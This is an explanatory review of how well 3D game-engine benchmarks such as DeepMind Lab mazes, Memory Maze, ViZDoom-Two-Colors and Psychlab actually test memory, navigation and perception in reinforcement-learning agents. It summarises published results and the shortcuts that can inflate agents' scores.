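The points are averages over the best five of 64 training runs with randomly chosen settings, so a typical run did worse. The timings and decoder results come from 100 test episodes with the single best agent. The human was a professional game player.

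The memoryless agent's 83% in the small fixed-goal maze is the clearest warning in these results. Because the walls and goal never moved, the network could store the solution in its weights as a rule linking each view to a turn. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the agent either did this or learned to follow walls. The decoder's accuracy fits the first explanation, since it picked the correct one of 50 squares from a single image 64% of the time.

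The gap between the two agents in each maze reflects more than memory. The depth-predicting agent also had more inputs and a bigger network, and it trained on the full value of the goal. The simpler agents learned badly with full rewards, so the researchers capped every reward at 1 when training them, which made a goal worth no more than an apple for the memoryless agent.

### Scores beside timings

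In the small random-goal maze, the depth-predicting agent reached 91% of the human score. It took 14.0 seconds on average to find the goal for the first time and 7.1 seconds to find it again, so it evidently used what it had learned earlier in the episode. The improvement was larger in the I-maze, where its time fell from 8.8 seconds to 2.5, while the memoryless agent took about 9 seconds every time.

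In the large random-goal maze, by contrast, the timings give no sign that the agent remembered the goal. It took 15.4 seconds to find the goal the first time and 15.0 seconds to find it again, even though it reached 59% of the human score and its position could usually be decoded. It did search better than the memoryless agent, which needed almost twice as long. But the timings cover only the goals that an agent reached, and the depth-predicting agent found the goal at least once in 79 of the 100 episodes, against 93 for the memoryless one. Mirowski and colleagues attributed the result to the maze's size, and expected their agents to struggle in mazes that change from episode to episode because an LSTM has limited memory.

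In the fixed-goal mazes, equal timings are no sign of forgetting, because the agent already knows from training where the goal is.

High decoder accuracy does not prove that an agent navigates well. In the I-maze, the decoder located the plain recurrent agent 88% of the time and the depth-predicting agent 62% of the time, but the plain agent scored fewer points (244). Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the higher-scoring agent had less need to know its exact position, because opposite arms require the same sequence of turns.

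### Two measures that separate finding from remembering

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, gave the comparison of timings an exact form. Suppose the agent reaches the goal N times in an episode, at time steps τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_N. The latency ratio is

(N − 1) · τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁)

One navigation score is the time an agent takes to first find the goal divided by its average time on later trips. An agent that reaches the goal at steps 300, 420, 540 and 660 needs 300 steps the first time and 120 on each later trip, so its ratio is 300 / 120 = 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the agent gained nothing from having already found the goal.

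The second measure, distance inefficiency, covers only the trips after the first find. It is the total distance the agent travelled on those trips divided by the sum of the shortest distances from each restart point to the goal. If three return trips of 12, 15 and 9 squares could have taken 8, 10 and 6 squares, the inefficiency is 36 / 24 = 1.5. A perfect navigator scores 1. Dhiman and colleagues approximate the shortest distances by counting squares along rows and columns.

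The four-corner maze from the previous section shows why both measures are useful. If the goal is in the last corner searched, an agent with memory takes 22 seconds to reach it the first time and 6 seconds on each later trip, so its latency ratio is 3.7 and its inefficiency is 1. The memoryless agent takes 22 seconds every time, so its latency ratio is 1 and its inefficiency is 3.7. An agent that learned a fixed goal in training scores 1 on both, so the latency ratio doesn't measure memory when the goal never moves.

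Dividing the first time by the later one in the 2016 timings gives about 2.0 in the small random-goal maze, 3.5 in the I-maze and 1.0 in the large random-goal maze. Ranking agents by this ratio can mislead, because a slow first search raises it. In the I-maze, the plain recurrent agent took 15.3 seconds and then 3.2, a ratio of 4.8, although the depth-predicting agent was faster both times.

Averaging ratios over episodes also pushes the result upwards. Suppose a memoryless agent reaches the goal twice per episode, and each search is equally likely to take 100 or 300 steps. The four possible episodes have ratios of 1, 1/3, 3 and 1, which average 1.33. An average slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence of memory, and one close to 1 suggests the agent isn't using memory.

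### A thousand training mazes

Dhiman and colleagues used these measures to test the effect of keeping less and less the same between episodes. They worked in DeepMind Lab with a simplified version of the 2016 agent, which had all the auxiliary tasks but did not receive its own speed as an input. An algorithm generated 1,100 mazes with random wall textures, and each episode lasted 1,200 steps.

| Stage | Start | Goal | Training maze | Result |
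|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | One | Close to the shortest route |
| 2 | Random | Fixed | One | Close to the shortest route |
| 3 | Fixed | New each episode | One | Returns faster than the first find, but by detours |
| 4 | Random | New each episode | One | Returns faster than the first find, but by detours |
| 5 | Random | New each episode | 1,000 | Returns no faster than the first find, with long detours |

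For the first four stages, the researchers trained a separate agent on each of ten mazes and tested it in that maze. They tested the fifth-stage agent on the same ten mazes, which were among its 1,000 training mazes. Its latency ratio was still close to 1, so it was failing to use map information even in mazes it had trained on.

Dhiman and colleagues then tested agents on 100 mazes not used in training. Reward rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, but not when it increased further to 500 and 1,000. They again found no sign in the latency ratio or the distance inefficiency that the agents were gathering and using map information. They suspect that the agents learned one average way of exploring, and that 100 mazes are enough to learn it.

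To test route choice directly, they put the agent trained on 1,000 mazes into two very simple maps with only two routes each to the goal. In the first, the agent tended to set off in whatever direction it was facing, and it took the shorter route 50.4% of the time (±12.8%). In the second, where the choice did not depend on its starting direction, it took the shorter route 42.6% of the time (±35.1%). Both results are close to chance, though the spread in the second is so wide that it is weak evidence by itself.

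The study tests one agent design, which it treats as representative. It shows that a standard agent of the time could score points in unseen mazes without using a map of them, but it can't show that reinforcement learning is unable to produce an agent that uses one. Later work has settled much of that question.

### Unseen mazes since then

In *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Brunner, Richter and colleagues (2017) gave a DeepMind Lab agent a map of its maze with the target marked. The agent also had a first-person view and a rough compass, but it had to work out its own position on the map. It trained on 100 mazes of up to 13 × 13 squares. In 900 test mazes, it found every target in sizes up to 9 × 9 and 91% of them at 21 × 21, usually by nearly the shortest route. Much of the skill came from the designers, who divided the agent into modules, wrote the route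 planner as a fixed procedure and gave the agent its true position during training.

In Zhao and Wong's *Learning to Navigate in Mazes with Novel Layouts using Abstract Top-down Maps* (2024), the agent is also given a map of the maze, but it learns for itself how its actions move it through it. After training on 20 mazes, the agent reached 16 of 20 distant goals in mazes it had not seen, while a simpler learned agent reached 9. This was easier than navigating from pixels, because the agent received its position and speed as numbers and a separate program gave it landmarks every five squares along the route.

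An agent without a floor plan has to build up its own knowledge of the maze. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced the main test of this, Memory Maze. It runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, rather than a game engine, but the agent sees the maze in first person, as in DeepMind Lab. Every episode has a new maze, so the agent cannot have learned the layout in training. The maze contains three to six coloured objects. The border of the image shows the colour of the object to find next, and each correct find earns 1 point. Memory Maze also avoids a weakness of DeepMind Lab, whose levels show a skyline from which an agent can easily work out where it is. The skyline may also have helped the position decoder in 2016.

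| Points per episode | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible routes, with full knowledge of the maze | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human player | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA, 2022 | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer, 2022 | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| R2I, 400 million training steps | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I with learning during the test, 2026 | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |

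The human scores come from one person, who played ten episodes in each maze size. The player collected points faster later in the episode, as expected if the task depends on memory. In 2022 the best agents scored higher than the player in the smallest maze but far lower in the largest. IMPALA learns its policy directly from reward, while Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains its policy on those predictions.

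*Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) introduced R2I, a relative of Dreamer with a memory designed for long sequences. R2I was the first to outscore the human player in the three smaller maze sizes. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026), published in November, reports the best results so far, using a version of R2I that keeps learning during the test. At the start of each episode, the agent copies its trained networks. As it walks, it trains the copy on a mixture of what it has just seen and old training data, so the world model adapts to that particular maze. The score in the largest size rose from 42.0 to 54.1, which is 80% of the human player's score.

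Two further results indicate that the gain comes from remembering the maze. The advantage over the ordinary R2I grew during the episode and reached 53.7% more reward per step after 4,000 steps. In a simplified 2D version of the mazes, the same amount of extra training on old data alone made no difference to R2I (171.7 points against 171.6). The drawback is that one episode in the largest maze takes about 39 minutes to run. The 2018 finding therefore no longer holds for agents in general. The best ones now use what they learn about an unseen maze, and in mazes of up to 13 × 13 squares they outscore the person who set the human standard.

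A maze's size is a poor guide to what it tests. *ForagerSim* (Musil, Kotík and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the largest Memory Maze layout in Unity but required the agent only to touch each object once, in any order. Because the agent never had to return to an object, wandering without memory was almost good enough. A memoryless agent scored 309, Dreamer 320 and a human player 339.

The same agents did much worse in a maze whose four arms each lead into a smaller maze, where one wrong turn wastes a lot of time. The memoryless agent scored 504, Dreamer 777 and the human 1,895. A simple robotics program, which draws a map as it goes and always heads for the nearest unexplored edge, scored 1,868. In a harder version, the agent had to alternate between a "home" well and wells elsewhere, with a signal that pointed to the distant wells but never home. Dreamer scored 272 and the human 1,133.

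When Musil and colleagues first ran the well task, they told the agent its position relative to the start. Dreamer learned to head for (0, 0) whenever the signal was off, dodging obstacles on the way, so it got home without knowing the layout. The researchers then removed the position from the agent's input. This kind of shortcut is typical in navigation tests and easy to miss from the score alone.

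Musil and colleagues conclude that the learned agents lack map-based reasoning. The mapping program's success supports this, though the program received its exact position. Training Dreamer on longer stretches of experience did not get it to the full difficulty. Poor exploration during training could explain part of the failure. They did not try R2I or learning during the test, so nobody knows yet how the strongest Memory Maze agents would do here.

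### Do the agents contain maps?

Better performance in unseen mazes suggests that agents build something like a map, and several groups have looked for one inside the networks. The simplest method extends the 2016 position decoder to the walls. Pasukonis and colleagues trained Dreamer's world model on recorded walks through Memory Maze, then trained a second network to predict the wall layout from the model's internal state and the walker's position. In the smallest mazes, the second network got 94.0% of the squares right, compared with 84.1% for a version without memory and 80.8% for always guessing the most likely layout. In the largest, the figures were 80.5%, 78.7% and 78.3%, so the state held almost nothing about the walls beyond the current view. This matches Dreamer's scores, which were excellent in the small mazes and very low in the large ones.

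Similar work has begun on language models that act as agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a small neural network that identified about 70% of the cells of a 2D grid from a model's internal activity. A linear decoder identified 39% on grids of 11 × 11 cells. Accuracy dropped after the model had reasoned about its move.

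Decoding shows that information is present, but an agent may never use it. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) also tested whether agents use it. They trained blind agents in scanned copies of real houses in the Habitat simulator, giving them only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading. In houses they had not trained in, the agents reached the goal 95% of the time, largely by following walls, while versions without memory almost always failed. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of walking.

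The researchers then copied the final memory of an agent that had reached its goal into a second agent, which had to make the same trip. The second agent took much shorter routes by leaving out the first one's detours. Its path efficiency was 85%, compared with 63% for the original agent. (This measure is roughly the inverse of distance inefficiency, with failures counted as zero.) A fairer comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory or one from an untrained network, which were 13 points less efficient than those with the copied memory. The copied memory worked equally well for the return trip from goal to start, so it was more than a list of moves to repeat. A decoder could also draw a floor plan from it that overlapped the true plan by 32.5% on average, against 12.5% for an untrained network's memory.

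This is the strongest evidence that navigation training can produce maps, but it does not necessarily apply to game-engine testbeds. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on agents with a depth camera, they found no convincing evidence of a map. They suspect that sight gives an agent easier ways to succeed, and that maps emerge only when those are missing. In a control experiment, a blind agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorized the shortest paths there. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

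Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, trained an agent with vision in DeepMind Lab. Its memory imitates a circuit in the hippocampus, a brain region in which some cells fire when an animal is in a particular place. After training in one maze with fixed walls, many of the agent's units were active only in certain places. To test whether these units mattered for navigation, the researchers scrambled the outgoing connections of the 32 units most closely tied to location. The average route to the goal grew from 1,065 frames to 2,794. Scrambling the 32 units least tied to location did not harm performance.

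The agent's spatial knowledge is largely specific to the maze in which it trained. It needed some 350 million frames of training to learn its first maze, about 50 million more when the goal moved, and about 150 million more for a new maze. Place-like units were also not necessary for success. An ordinary LSTM agent with richer visual input reached the goal in 93% of episodes in the same maze, though its units showed no tie to particular places.

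## Which tasks test memory?

A level can hide information from the agent and still be solvable without memory. In the four-corner maze described earlier, the goal is out of sight most of the time, yet an agent without memory earns 61% of the score of an agent with memory. Researchers therefore need to know whether a task requires memory before using it to measure memory.

### Following the wall

A walker can find any goal in a maze without loops, and remember nothing, by keeping their right hand on the wall. At every junction the walker turns right if possible, otherwise goes straight on, otherwise turns left, and at a dead end turns round. Each choice depends only on the openings visible at that moment, and the rule eventually leads through every corridor.

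*POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy et al., 2023) uses this rule to question whether maze tasks test memory. In a maze with loops, a strict wall-follower can circle the same block forever, but trained policies usually keep some randomness, and one random turn can break the circle. The paper also cites a 1978 result that an explorer can cover any maze while storing no more than two past locations. Searching for an item, covering an area and moving to a coordinate all reduce to exploring a maze, so the argument applies to most navigation tasks. The paper claims only that these tasks may demand very little memory, not that they are easy.

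POPGym is a set of 15 small, fast tasks in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state. Morad and colleagues trained 13 types of network on them, 11 with some form of memory and 2 without. Two of the tasks are 2D mazes with a new layout in every episode, where the agent sees only the squares next to it. The agent is rewarded for each newly visited square in one maze task and for finding the exit in the other, and scores can range from −1 to 1.

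The plain memoryless network scored highest on almost all the maze tasks. On the easiest escape task it scored 0.961, against 0.959 for the GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and 0.920 for the LSTM. On the hardest exploration task it scored 0.858, against 0.559 for a network with a window of the last four steps and −0.206 for the LSTM. Morad and colleagues conclude that good results on navigation alone are weak evidence for a new memory design, which may have won only because it has more trainable parameters.

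The wall-following argument applies much less to returning to a goal than to finding it the first time. A wall-follower takes just as long to find the goal again, so memory still helps in a task that rewards getting back to it quickly.

Knowing the current step number can also make up for a lack of memory. The second memoryless network in POPGym received this number as an extra input. It nearly solved the easy version of a pole-balancing task from which the designers had removed all positions, even though the step number does not reveal them. Morad and colleagues had not expected this, and they recommend such a network as a standard comparison in memory studies.

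### Measuring the need for memory

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check to run on a task before trusting its scores. It defines a task as memory-improvable if agents with more information about the task's state score higher than agents with less, other factors being roughly equal.

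Their example is the game Battleship. Four ships, 5, 4, 3 and 2 squares long, lie hidden on a board of 10 × 10 squares. Each shot costs 1 point and sinking the whole fleet earns 100, so the final score is 100 minus the number of shots. The agent could receive any of three inputs:

1. **Last shot only.** The agent learns where it last fired and whether it hit.
2. **Perfect memory.** The agent sees a grid of all its hits and misses so far.
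3. **Full state.** The agent also sees the ships.

An agent that sees the full state needs 14 shots and scores 86, which no amount of memory could match. Firing at random without repeats takes about 94 shots on average, for a score of about 6. Perfect memory is the fairer target, because an agent that saw only its last shot but remembered every shot would know exactly what that grid shows.

To check whether a task tests memory, researchers first compare a memoryless agent on the poorer input with an agent on a richer input. The first agent's score is the floor and the second's is the ceiling. If there is no gap, either memory cannot help or something else, such as the training settings, is limiting both agents. If there is a gap, the researchers train agents with memory on the poorer input and measure how much of the gap these agents close. Tao and colleagues assembled POBAX, a set of tasks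 on which three memory methods all scored between the floor and the ceiling, averaged over 30 runs.

Keeping "all other factors equal" was hard. In a popular group of tests, the agent controls a simulated walking body but sees only the positions or only the speeds of its joints. Tao and colleagues found that, more often than not, a recurrent agent with this partial view beat a memoryless agent that saw everything, for instance when the recurrent agent saw only the positions of a four-legged "ant". Memory can't explain that lead, since the memoryless agent already had the information the recurrent one had to reconstruct. The recurrent network was apparently just better at learning these tasks. A researcher who compared recurrent and memoryless agents only on the partial view would have credited memory with an advantage that came from the type of network. Tao and colleagues kept only two of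 these tests, and in both they gave the agent that saw everything a recurrent network too.

Training settings can also distort the comparison. Tao and colleagues trained agents on a 2D version of a DeepMind Lab maze, running either 64 or 256 copies at once for the same total number of steps, and the number of copies changed the results.

Tao and colleagues' own Battleship test shows how much the details of a task matter. Its upper bound on performance comes from a strategy computed in advance rather than from a trained agent with a better input. The program also blocks repeat shots, so even a memoryless agent doesn't have to remember which squares it has tried. POPGym's Battleship task allows repeat shots but deducts points for them, and memory helped little there. Morad and colleagues suspected the learning algorithm, while Tao and colleagues attribute the result to settings that were not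 tuned for the task. The different rules may also be a reason, and neither study separates the three explanations.

A task that requires memory may still be a poor test of it. Tao and colleagues left the largest of three DeepMind Lab mazes out of the POBAX benchmark because its rewards were so rare that exploration became a serious obstacle for all three memory methods.

### DeepMind's thirteen memory tasks

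*Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (2019) presents 13 memory tasks. Five run in DeepMind Lab, four of them in its simulated psychology laboratory, and eight run in Unity. In the laboratory tasks, the agent looks at pictures on a screen and must, for example, indicate whether it has seen a picture before. In the Unity tasks, it compares two rooms, returns to a goal in an arena, or works out the order of a chain of objects from pairs of neighbours.

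Each task has held-out levels that place different demands on memory than the training levels do. In most of the room-comparison tasks, gates hold the agent in the corridor between the rooms for 0 or 10 seconds during training. One held-out level uses 5 seconds, between the training values (interpolation), and another uses 15, beyond them (extrapolation). The held-out levels also use new material, such as new colours or pictures, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising what it saw in training.

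In the human-normalised scores below, 0 is random play and 100 is a human player on the same level. The "store" is an external memory that keeps a record of each recent step and returns the ten records most similar to the current situation.

| Agent | Training levels | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 33.9 | 23.0 | 19.7 |
| LSTM | 73.0 | 40.2 | 35.6 |
| LSTM with store | 78.7 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
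| LSTM with store, also trained to predict what it will see next | 92.9 | 56.2 | 52.6 |

Memory clearly helps, but the memoryless agent's score of 33.9 needs explaining. In the picture-recognition task, the agent answers yes or no to 50 pictures by looking left or right. The human got 49.4 right. The random agent got 0.04, presumably because random head movements hardly ever amount to an answer. The memoryless agent got 26.9, or 54 on the normalised scale. But tossing a coin for every question would give 25 right answers, so a score of 54 means the agent remembered almost nothing. If coin-tossing counted as zero, the memoryless agent would score 8.

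The plain LSTM has memory but scored only 27.1 on the same task. With the store and the prediction training, it scored 49.9, slightly more than the human. On 75 new pictures it scored 72.5, against 74.2 for the human, so the ability carried over to unfamiliar material.

In other tasks, scores fell sharply on held-out levels, but memory may not be the reason. In one Unity arena, the goal is invisible and the only landmark is the sky. The best agent reached the goal 13.0 times per episode in training, while the human managed 4.9. In a held-out, medium-sized arena, the agent's score fell to 0.23, against 0.15 for random play and 1.7 for the human. The goal had always been in the north-west or south-east quarter during training, but in the held-out levels it was in one of the other two. An agent that has learned to search only two quarters may never find the goal, so it would have no location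 to remember.

### Looking before remembering

Two of the room-comparison tasks separate remembering from exploring. In both, the first room holds two coloured blocks. A corridor leads to a second room where one block has changed colour, and the agent earns a point for going to that block. In the "basic" version, the agent can leave the first room without looking at the blocks. In the "passive" version, the blocks stand next to the corridor entrance, so the agent always sees them.

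The plain LSTM scored 0.95 in the passive version, so it could evidently remember two colours for the length of a corridor. It scored 0.46 in the basic version, about what guessing between two blocks would give, because it never learned to look at the blocks first. A researcher who had run only the basic version might have concluded that the LSTM had a poor memory. With the store and the prediction training, the agent scored 0.96 in the passive version and 0.90 in the basic one.

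Learning to look is hard because the reward comes only in the second room. Working out which earlier decision led to a late reward is called credit assignment.

A much simpler task, the T-maze, removes the need to explore or to take useful early actions. The agent sees a clue, "left" or "right", walks down a corridor where it can only go forward, and must take the matching turn at the end. Credit assignment is still difficult during training, because the learning program has to trace the reward at the junction back to the moment when the network could have stored the clue. *Memo* (2025) describes a T-maze with a delay of 10,000 steps. One agent kept a running summary of its past, and the learning signal had to travel back through every update of that summary. This agent never scored perfectly on three consecutive checks during training. An agent can therefore fail a pure memory test because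 it has not learned what to store, even if its memory is large enough.

*EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with questions about games they have played. To separate remembering from exploring, it also gives every model the same questions about one recorded game.

### One colour to remember in Doom

ViZDoom-Two-Colors is a memory test built on the Doom engine. The agent stands in a room full of red and green objects while its health steadily drains. Objects of one colour restore health and add 1 point, and objects of the other reduce health and subtract 1 point. The good colour changes at random between episodes, and a column in the room shows which it is.

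The colour of the column is one bit of information, and the agent has several ways to get it without long-term memory. Researchers have closed them one by one:

- **Watching its own health.** If the agent can see its health or its rewards, one object is enough to reveal the good colour. *Explain My Surprise* (2022), which adapted the task from earlier work, therefore withholds both from the agent.
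- **Looking at the column again.** In the easier version, which *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) describes, the column stays in place, so the agent can check it whenever it is in view. In a harder version the column disappears after 45 steps.
- **Copying the last choice.** An agent could pick up whatever colour it picked up last time, which takes only short-term memory. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023) argues that this policy is unstable, because one mistake leads to more of the wrong colour.

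Suppose the agent starts with the right colour and copies its previous choice, but picks the opposite colour by accident one time in ten. After ten objects, the chance that its current choice is right is (1 + 0.8¹⁰) / 2, or about 55%. An agent that remembers the column would still be right 90% of the time.

*Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* also removes the exploration problem when it records games for training. The agent always starts facing the column, so it cannot miss the clue. The remaining weakness is that the task requires little memory, so an agent that can remember one colour for a whole episode may still be unable to remember a floor plan.

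### Memory Maze

Pasukonis and colleagues designed Memory Maze in response to these limits. They objected that DeepMind's T-maze and arena tasks require the agent to remember only one bit or one position, and that in many of them the agent starts far from the goal. They wanted a test that requires remembering several things at once, without interference from exploration and credit assignment.

The agent has to find coloured objects on request, over and over, in a MuJoCo maze that is new in every episode. An episode lasts from 1,000 steps in the smallest of the four maze sizes to 4,000 in the largest, or about 4 to 17 minutes at the human player's speed. Because the layout is random, the agent sometimes starts next to the right object, so even an untrained agent earns some points and learns early what the task is. After that, it can improve mainly by remembering where the other objects are.

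The human player earned about 75% of the maximum in all four sizes. Pasukonis and colleagues did not train a memoryless agent, so their comparison lacks the baseline that Tao and colleagues recommend. Instead, they tested the need for memory by using the correct object locations to train one version of the Dreamer agent to predict where all the objects were, including those out of view. Its score rose from 31.4 to 44.5 in the 11 × 11 mazes, from 21.4 to 37.3 in the 13 × 13 mazes, and from 5.6 to 14.7 in the largest. The extra training might also have improved the agent's perception. But without it, the same version of Dreamer came within two points of the maximum in the smallest mazes, so it could evidently recognise the objects. Poor memory is therefore the more likely reason for its low scores in the larger mazes.

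How an agent trains also affects how much it remembers. Dreamer normally learns from short sequences and starts each one with an empty memory. The version in the comparison above carried its memory over between sequences, which raised its score in the 11 × 11 mazes from 20.4 to 31.4. Longer training also helped IMPALA, whose score in the largest mazes rose from 17.7 to 27.7 when training continued from 100 million to 400 million steps. R2I was also trained for 400 million steps in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, so some of the progress since 2022 is due to longer training.

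The best agent so far, the version of R2I that keeps learning during the test, reaches 80% of the human score in the largest mazes. Burchi and colleagues also found that, without this learning, the agent's predictions of what it would see accumulated errors as it predicted further ahead.

### Overwriting an old memory

In Memory Maze the objects stay in place for the whole episode, and in ViZDoom-Two-Colors the good colour never changes, so an agent can succeed in both without correcting anything it has stored. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the ability to correct stored information with two simple tasks outside any game engine.

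The first, the Endless T-Maze, is a chain of T-mazes. Every corridor begins with a new clue that cancels the previous one, and the agent must turn correctly at every junction. Guessing works half the time with one corridor, but only about once in 1,000 attempts with ten, so this design also avoids the high scores that guessing produced in the picture-recognition task. The researchers compared a memoryless agent with four that had memory:

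- an LSTM;
- FFM, in which stored information fades according to fixed rules;
- SHM, which learns how strongly to keep each part of its memory;
- GTrXL, a transformer that keeps a record of earlier steps.

The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent made every turn correctly, when corridors were at most five steps long.

| Corridors | Length | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
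| 1 | Always 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | Always 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 1 | Random | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 10 | Random | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LSTM, a design from 1997, did best, scoring at least 0.98 in 14 of the 16 combinations of corridor number and length. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute this to its forget gate, a learned control that sets how much of the old memory to erase at each step. To test the idea, they also trained a recurrent network without gates, which succeeded in only a few of the settings, and a GRU, which has fewer gates than the LSTM and performed between the two.

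The transformer's results show that these scores don't measure memory alone. It scored 0.50 with one corridor, no better than guessing, but 0.61 with ten corridors of the same length, where guessing would almost always fail. It could evidently store and replace clues, so its failure on the easier task must come from training. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that transformers train unstably when rewards are rare.

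DeepMind's 2019 results may show a parallel in a 3D world. In the task called What Then Where, the agent sees a digit and, after a delay, must look towards the place where that digit appeared among four. Each trial uses a new digit, so the last one is no longer useful. This was the only one of the 13 tasks where the plain LSTM beat every other agent, with 37.2 correct answers out of 50, against 24.2 for the LSTM with store and prediction training. A store that keeps every old digit may return the wrong one. The evidence is thin, though, because the plain LSTM scored at chance in another task that uses new patterns in each trial.

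In the second task from 2026, Color-Cubes, the agent walks on a small grid and must reach a cube of a given colour, while the other cubes occasionally jump to new places. All five agents scored zero in both harder versions, which have three cubes on a 5 × 5 grid. Shchendrigin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents' memories cannot keep several changing facts in order. But the study has no comparison agent that sees the full state, so the zeros could equally come from poor exploration or too little training. In the simplest version, with one cube and nothing to overwrite, the LSTM succeeded in only 52% of episodes, so it had some difficulty other than overwriting.

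### Do agents in 3D worlds take shortcuts?

Shchendrigin and colleagues also write that agents in first-person worlds such as DeepMind Lab often rely on "perceptual shortcuts instead of true long-term memory". The claim is one sentence in their review of earlier work, with no experiment or source to support it, and their own tasks have no 3D images.

Some of the navigation results described earlier support the claim. A memoryless agent did well in a small maze with a fixed goal, and Dreamer used its coordinates to find its way home. DeepMind Lab's skyline may also reveal the agent's location, though Pasukonis and colleagues did not retrain agents without it to measure the effect.

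But memoryless agents do badly in many first-person tasks. In the passive room-comparison task, the memoryless agent scored 0.22 and the LSTM 0.95. DeepMind's arena with the invisible goal is a better test of the skyline argument, because the sky is the only landmark there. The memoryless agent reached the goal 1.8 times per episode, against 7.6 for the LSTM and 13.0 for the best agent. An agent can work out where it is from the skyline, but it still has to remember where the goal was.

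## Can one mental ability be tested at a time?

Most 3D levels require several abilities, such as seeing, steering and sometimes remembering, and an agent's score combines them in one number. Many levels can also be solved in more than one way. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) argued in *Psychlab* that the richness that makes 3D worlds good for training also makes it hard to tell what an agent has learned in them. The same problem arises when people play these levels.

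Psychologists have tried to test mental abilities separately for about 150 years by running controlled experiments, which vary one factor and keep the rest the same. Two research groups have rebuilt such experiments in game engines. DeepMind's Psychlab uses experiments on vision and memory, and Animal-AI, from a team based mainly at Imperial College London and Cambridge, uses experiments first done on animals.

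### A laboratory inside DeepMind Lab

Psychlab is a room in DeepMind Lab. The agent stands on a platform in front of a large virtual computer monitor and can look away from it. It starts each trial by looking at a red cross in the middle of the screen and answers by looking at one of the pictures that then appear. A human player does the same with a mouse. The agent's inputs and controls are the same as in other DeepMind Lab levels, so researchers can test an existing agent without altering it.

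Experimenters write the tasks in Lua, using three kinds of building block. A widget is a picture at a given place on the screen. A callback is a function that the program runs when something happens, for example when the agent's gaze enters a widget. A timer runs a callback after a set delay. A test of short-term visual memory, called change detection, could look like this in simplified form:

```
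1  agent looks at the cross:  show four coloured shapes
2  after 1 second:            remove them
3  after 2 more seconds:      show four shapes, one of them perhaps changed,
                              and two buttons, "same" and "different"
4  agent looks at a button:   add 1 if it is the right one, then end the trial
```

The agent receives 1 point for a correct trial and nothing otherwise. Leibo and colleagues also tried taking points away for wrong answers and giving small rewards for looking at the cross, but both made learning slower and less stable.

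### Staircases and thresholds

An optician measures eyesight by showing smaller and smaller letters until the patient can't read them. Psychlab measures agents in a similar way. The experimenter varies one property of the picture, such as its size, and plots the share of correct answers against it. The curve is usually S-shaped. The agent's threshold is the size at which accuracy passes a chosen mark, such as 75%.

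An adaptive staircase finds this region without wasting trials on pictures that are far too easy or too hard. The experimenter sorts the trials into levels of difficulty, and the program adjusts the agent's level as it performs better or worse. When the agent is at level 3, for example, the program chooses with equal probability among a trial at level 3, a trial at level 4, and a trial at a random level from 1 to 3. If the agent gets at least 75% of the level 4 trials right, it moves up to level 4. If it gets fewer than 50% of the level 3 trials right, it drops to level 2. The random trials supply data for the easy part of the curve and keep the network from forgetting what it learned there. The staircase restarts from the easiest level in every three-minute episode.

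A staircase gives better agents harder trials, so the raw score is hard to interpret. The threshold is easier to interpret because its units also apply outside the test. For example, an agent that can identify shapes down to 10 pixels may be able to read signs 12 pixels high, but nobody could infer that from an average reward of 31.

For an agent that is still learning, the staircase also acts as a curriculum. An untrained agent answers at random and stays on the easiest trials until it has learned them. Its final threshold therefore depends partly on how well this curriculum suits it.

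### How well an agent sees

Leibo and colleagues used Psychlab to examine UNREAL, a 2016 DeepMind agent unrelated to the Unreal game engine. UNREAL combines image-processing layers with an LSTM and trains on additional tasks such as predicting the next reward. At the time, it was among the best agents in DeepMind Lab.

The eyesight test shows a ring with a gap, and the agent must report which way the gap points. UNREAL's accuracy followed the same S-shaped curve as a person's, but it needed larger rings, even when the person saw the screen at the agent's resolution of 84 × 84 pixels. Since the person could read smaller rings at that resolution, the image contained the information and UNREAL's network must have failed to use it. Leibo and colleagues suspect that the network loses fine detail when its layers shrink the image. When the rings were made fainter, UNREAL did worse than the person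 at moderate contrast but better at the lowest contrast.

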